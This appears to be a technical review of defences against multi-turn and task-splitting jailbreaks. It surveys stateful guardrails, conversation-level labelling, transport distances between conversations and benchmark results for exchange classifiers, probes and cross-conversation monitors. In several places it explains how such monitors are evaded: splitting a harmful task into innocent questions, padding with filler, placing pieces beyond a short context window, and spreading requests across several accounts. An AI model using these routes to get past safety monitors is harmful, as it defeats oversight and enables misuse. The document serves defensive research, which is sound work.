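Suppose a harmful task needs the answers to three harmless questions. One person asks all three in one week, and three people ask one each in another week, with the rest of the traffic unchanged. The two weeks contain identical sets of messages, so the distance between their distributions of single messages is zero under any ground cost. Any classifier that scores messages separately gives the same scores in both weeks, even though one person gathers all three answers only in the first.

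Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of this kind of failure. A session $S$ consists of turns $t_1,\dots,t_n$, each made up of a user's message and the model's response. The session fits the definition if it violates the policy as a whole, if a scorer $g$ that sees one turn at a time stays below its threshold throughout, and if a scorer $G$ that also sees the history reaches its own threshold:

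$$y(S)=1,\qquad \max_i g(t_i)<\tau,\qquad \max_i G(t_i\mid S_{1\dots i-1})\ge\theta.$$

The definition depends on the scorer $g$, so it also covers sessions with an openly harmful turn that a weak classifier missed. A better single-turn classifier would catch those turns, but it would not help with the three harmless questions.

Representing that case requires each training example to be a whole conversation $C=(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ with its own label $y$. The robust objective keeps its form, but the loss $L(\theta,C,y)$ replaces the loss on one message. The adversary can now reword the three questions without changing the conversation's harmful label, so a rewording that the classifier misses counts as an error during training.

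The label must describe the combination, and many conversation-level labels don't. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) scores a conversation by its worst single turn, so it would rate the three questions as safe if each answer was harmless. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) labels a training conversation as a jailbreak if any of the model's answers contains harmful content. This catches requests whose purpose emerges gradually, but only if at least one answer is harmful. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used human annotations of whole dialogues to train a model to look for hidden malicious intent. Images also need wider labels. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) found that judging one prompt or one image was not enough when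 a series of generated images told a hateful story.

One label per conversation causes a difficulty for classifiers that give scores as the conversation proceeds. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for the opening toward 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues met this problem when training probes on exchanges. They weighted the loss at each token $t$ by

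$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw harm score, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. If the raw score is −4 in the opening and 3 in the harmful part, a token in the harmful part gets about 1,100 times the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the loss on any confident false alarm.

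### A ground cost for conversations

A transport ball around a set of conversations needs a cost for turning one conversation into another. Lavi, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021), in *We've had this conversation before*, offer a candidate called convED, designed for customer service. It is an edit distance in which the units are messages rather than words. In their example, inserting or deleting a message costs 1. Replacing message $u$ with message $v$ costs

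$$w(u,v)=\begin{cases}\alpha\big(1-\cos(E(u),E(v))\big) & \text{same speaker},\\ \infty & \text{different speakers},\end{cases}$$

where $E$ is a sentence embedding and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest set of edits.

They compared convED with the distance between averaged sentence embeddings, which ignores the order of the messages. Annotators judged which of two conversations was more like a third, only in cases where the two measures disagreed. In the 229 cases where at least four of five annotators agreed, the majority sided with convED 73.3% of the time. The two measures agree on about two-thirds of randomly chosen cases, so convED's overall advantage is smaller than 73.3% suggests. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark that includes a test of dialogue distances, reports finding no metric designed for raw dialogue text, although convED is one.

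For safety, however, convED would give the wrong distance between some conversations. If an attacker adds 40 messages of small talk to the three questions, the new conversation is at a distance of 40 from the original, but the harm is intact. Replacing one of the three questions with an unrelated one changes the conversation by a distance of at most 2 and may remove the harm. A distance suited to safety would have to count filler as almost no change and the loss of an essential piece as a large one. This is the label-preservation problem again, at the level of conversations.

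The messages also depend on one another. If the adversary rewords a user's question, the model might give a different answer, and the user's next message might no longer make sense. Editing a stored transcript can therefore produce a conversation that would never occur. Running the language model again after each change avoids this, but the search for the worst conversation then takes much more computation.

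### The order in which information arrives

Even with a good cost function, the ordinary Wasserstein distance compares finished conversations. It doesn't account for the information available to a monitor partway through, which matters if the monitor has to intervene before the end.

Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance*, give a two-step example that is easy to apply to conversations. Each message is a number, and the second is equally likely to be 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless). In distribution $\mu$, the opening message is always 0.50. In distribution $\nu$, it is 0.51 before a harmful message and 0.49 before a harmless one. Conversations with the same ending differ by only 0.01 between the two distributions, so the ordinary Wasserstein distance is tiny. But a monitor that must decide after the opening message can always predict the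 second one correctly under $\nu$, while under $\mu$ it can only guess.

The adapted Wasserstein distance, also called the nested distance, restricts the couplings. Let $X$ be a conversation from one distribution and $Y$ its partner from the other. A coupling is causal if, for every step $t$ before the last,

$$Y_t \text{ is independent of } (X_{t+1},\dots,X_T)\text{ given }(X_1,\dots,X_t).$$

In other words, the plan may choose $Y_t$ using what has happened in $X$ so far, but not what happens later. A bicausal coupling satisfies this condition in both directions. The adapted distance is the lowest cost over bicausal couplings:

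$$\mathcal{AW}(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\pi\text{ bicausal}}\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T d(X_t,Y_t)\Big].$$

For two steps, the adapted distance is the smallest average distance achievable by matching the openings, where the distance for each match includes the Wasserstein distance between what can follow. In the example, matching the openings contributes 0.01. After the opening, $\mu$ still has an even chance of either ending while $\nu$ has only one possible ending, and the distance between these distributions of endings is 0.5. The adapted distance is therefore 0.51.

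Backhoff and colleagues credit Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler with recognizing the value of this distance for planning problems with several stages, and take the term "causal" from Rémi Lassalle. *Fundamental Properties of Process Distances* (Backhoff Veraguas, Beiglböck and colleagues, including Pichler, 2017) mainly argues that comparing the overall distributions is not enough, because information is part of a process. *Nested Sinkhorn Divergence To Compute The Nested Distance* (2021) likewise concludes that the ordinary distance can't distinguish processes with different flows of information. *The Wasserstein space of stochastic processes* (2021) defines the distance for steps in any space with a metric, which could in principle be a space of messages rather than numbers or vectors.

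Researchers have also built ambiguity sets from causal transport. Han (2022), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with a causality constraint and structural information*, proves strong duality for such a set and tests the method on stock indices and market volatility. *Duality of causal distributionally robust optimization* (2024) studies the dual for general costs. The causality condition makes the search harder, because it can no longer independently alter conversations that share an opening. Han's dual handles this by also minimizing over test functions, which neural networks approximate.

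Searches found no work that applies the adapted distance to conversations. The closest is *SOL* (2026), which compares collections of texts using an approximate Wasserstein distance without the causal restriction. Token sequences have no natural distance based on meaning, so *SOL* represents each text by the internal vectors a language model computes for its tokens.

Anyone who tried this would face a sampling problem. Long conversations rarely begin with exactly the same words, so each opening in a training set usually has only one continuation, which makes the ending look predetermined. Backhoff and colleagues therefore group similar values before estimating the distance. Under smoothness assumptions, their error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/(dT)}$ for $n$ sampled sequences of $T$ steps, each with $d\geq3$ dimensions. With eight messages of 768 numbers each, a million conversations give a factor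 of 0.998, so the bound would hardly shrink.

The bicausal condition may also exclude attacks that a safety classifier should withstand. In the two-message example, suppose that $\nu$ is the training distribution. An attacker can hide the warning sign by changing both openings to 0.50. This is a change of 0.01, but the adapted distance counts it as 0.51. A one-way causal condition, applied from the training conversations to the altered ones, allows the change and counts it as 0.01. But it still prevents the attacker from choosing an opening to suit a later request, which a person with a plan can easily do. A better restriction might let the user's altered messages depend on the whole plan, and require only that they not depend on answers the model has not yet given.

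### Classifiers that read whole exchanges

Deployed classifiers take more context as input and learn from labeled examples, without using any of this mathematics. One of the best-tested designs is Anthropic's exchange classifier, which scores an answer together with its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues expected it to help against requests hidden in scattered fragments, because the fragments often become recognizable when the model starts to reassemble them.

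Two redesigns then reduced the computation needed for exchange classification. The first used a smaller exchange classifier to screen all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. The second replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The table compares these designs with the older system of separate prompt and answer classifiers.

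| System | Serious weaknesses found | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Having the classifier read the exchange lowered both the refusal rate and the rate of discovered weaknesses, so extra context doesn't have to cause more false alarms. The savings in compute came partly from newer models and more efficient software. The counts of weaknesses are small, and experts working outside the main testing program found ways to get the system with two exchange classifiers to answer all the target questions.

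Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a classifier for longer conversations. One model turns each message into vectors, and a second looks for patterns across up to 24 messages, going back to individual words when necessary. They trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others.

| Classifier | Jailbreak conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
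|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same message vectors, averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The second row is the most informative comparison because it changes only how the classifier combines the messages. Averaging dilutes a few suspicious messages among many ordinary ones. The last row changes the model and its training as well as the amount of context, so it can't isolate the effect of the short window. The full model also had an advantage because it was trained on the same broad types of attack as those in the test.

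### Keeping a running judgment

A classifier can instead keep a summary of the conversation and update it after each message. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, do this with a recurrent network, which combines its previous state $h_{t-1}$ with a vector $e_t$ for the new message:

$$h_t=\mathrm{RNN}(h_{t-1},e_t).$$

The score depends on both $h_t$ and $e_t$, so that an openly harmful message still stands out. The state has a fixed size, and the time per message doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues at the guardrail company Highflame tested the method on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks, which implies it flagged about 3.5% of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian 3.3 raised about as many false alarms but caught only 57%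 of the jailbreaks.

More context did not help the general guard models in this test. On a measure that combines recall with precision, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with the whole conversation and 0.51 with only the last five turns. Granite Guardian scored 0.65 and 0.67, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.51 both ways. But an attacker can get around a short window by placing the pieces of a harmful request further apart than the window reaches.

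Mishra and colleagues track how far the conversation has moved from its starting topic, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether refusals are becoming less frequent. Their system measures drift from the start of the session, so it can detect a large change of subject made in small steps. A weighted sum of the three signals ranked a harmful session above a harmless one only about 60% of the time. A small recurrent network that also received other features reached 91.9% on attacks written by people, but a version of Qwen3Guard that read the full transcript reached 99.7%. These conversations had only three user messages each, so the full transcript contained little text that could obscure the important parts.

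The harmful and harmless conversations in that test also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to separate. Mishra and colleagues found a more extreme problem in the existing CoSafe collection. All the harmful sessions they used had three user messages and all the harmless ones had one, so counting messages separated them perfectly. They built a benchmark in which every session has eight user messages. When they left one type of attack out of training and tested on it, the network ranked sessions correctly only about 65% of the time.

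### Compute and false alarms

A transformer compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length of the input. Hu, Salih and colleagues calculate that joining 24 messages of 256 tokens produces 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Processing the messages separately takes about 1.6 million, plus a relatively small amount to combine them. Keeping a running state takes even less computation. Albrethsen and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds per message for their system, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 125 for Granite Guardian.

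False alarms can accumulate over a conversation. If a monitor makes a decision after every message, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag about 5% of harmless 50-message conversations. Real errors are not independent, so the figure could be much lower, but an operator still needs to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for whole conversations.

Google DeepMind's probes show how hard this balance can be. Kramár and colleagues tested them on conversations that begin innocently and become openly malicious, and on harmless security conversations that develop similarly.

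| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts added | 9.4% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Attention probe, using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The probes had multi-turn examples in their training data, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the errors. The harmless conversations were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer false alarms. The attention probe missed 35.9% of multi-turn attacks. Adding the resource-intensive long prompts to its training data reduced this to 29.3%, which was still more than the windowed probe missed.

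### Tasks divided among separate conversations

A classifier that reads each conversation separately can't connect one with another. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) studies monitors that track a user across conversations. In its threat model, an attacker uses a weak model without safeguards to divide a harmful task into innocent-looking questions for a stronger model. On 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about biology, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. Attackers using the paper's improved method of dividing the questions got 50.6% right.

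Llama Guard 3 ranked a piece of a harmful task above a piece of a permitted one only 60% of the time, and 76% after training on such pieces. The low figure may reflect the labels rather than a failure by the classifier. Brown and colleagues labeled each piece by the task it came from, so many pieces labeled harmful may be harmless questions. A classifier trained to flag them would also flag the same questions when other people ask them for ordinary reasons.

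Their monitor therefore uses the single-message score only to select each user's 30 most suspicious requests. It gives these to a second model, which judges the user. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, harmful users ranked above harmless ones 86% of the time, compared with 71% for single requests. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, the figure rose only from 76% to 79%, so most of the benefit depended on a model that could recognize how the requests fitted together.

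Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones. If 20 pieces of a harmful task are spread evenly among 400 requests, the last 30 contain one or two pieces on average. The 30 most suspicious requests could include all 20, but only if the first score ranks them highly. At 76% accuracy, about 91 of the 380 harmless requests would outrank a typical piece, and many pieces would never reach the judge. Brown and colleagues found that attackers who mixed in enough harmless requests could still greatly increase the monitor's false positive rate. The monitor also depends on the operator being able to link all of a user's requests to one account, so an attacker with several accounts can divide the task among them.
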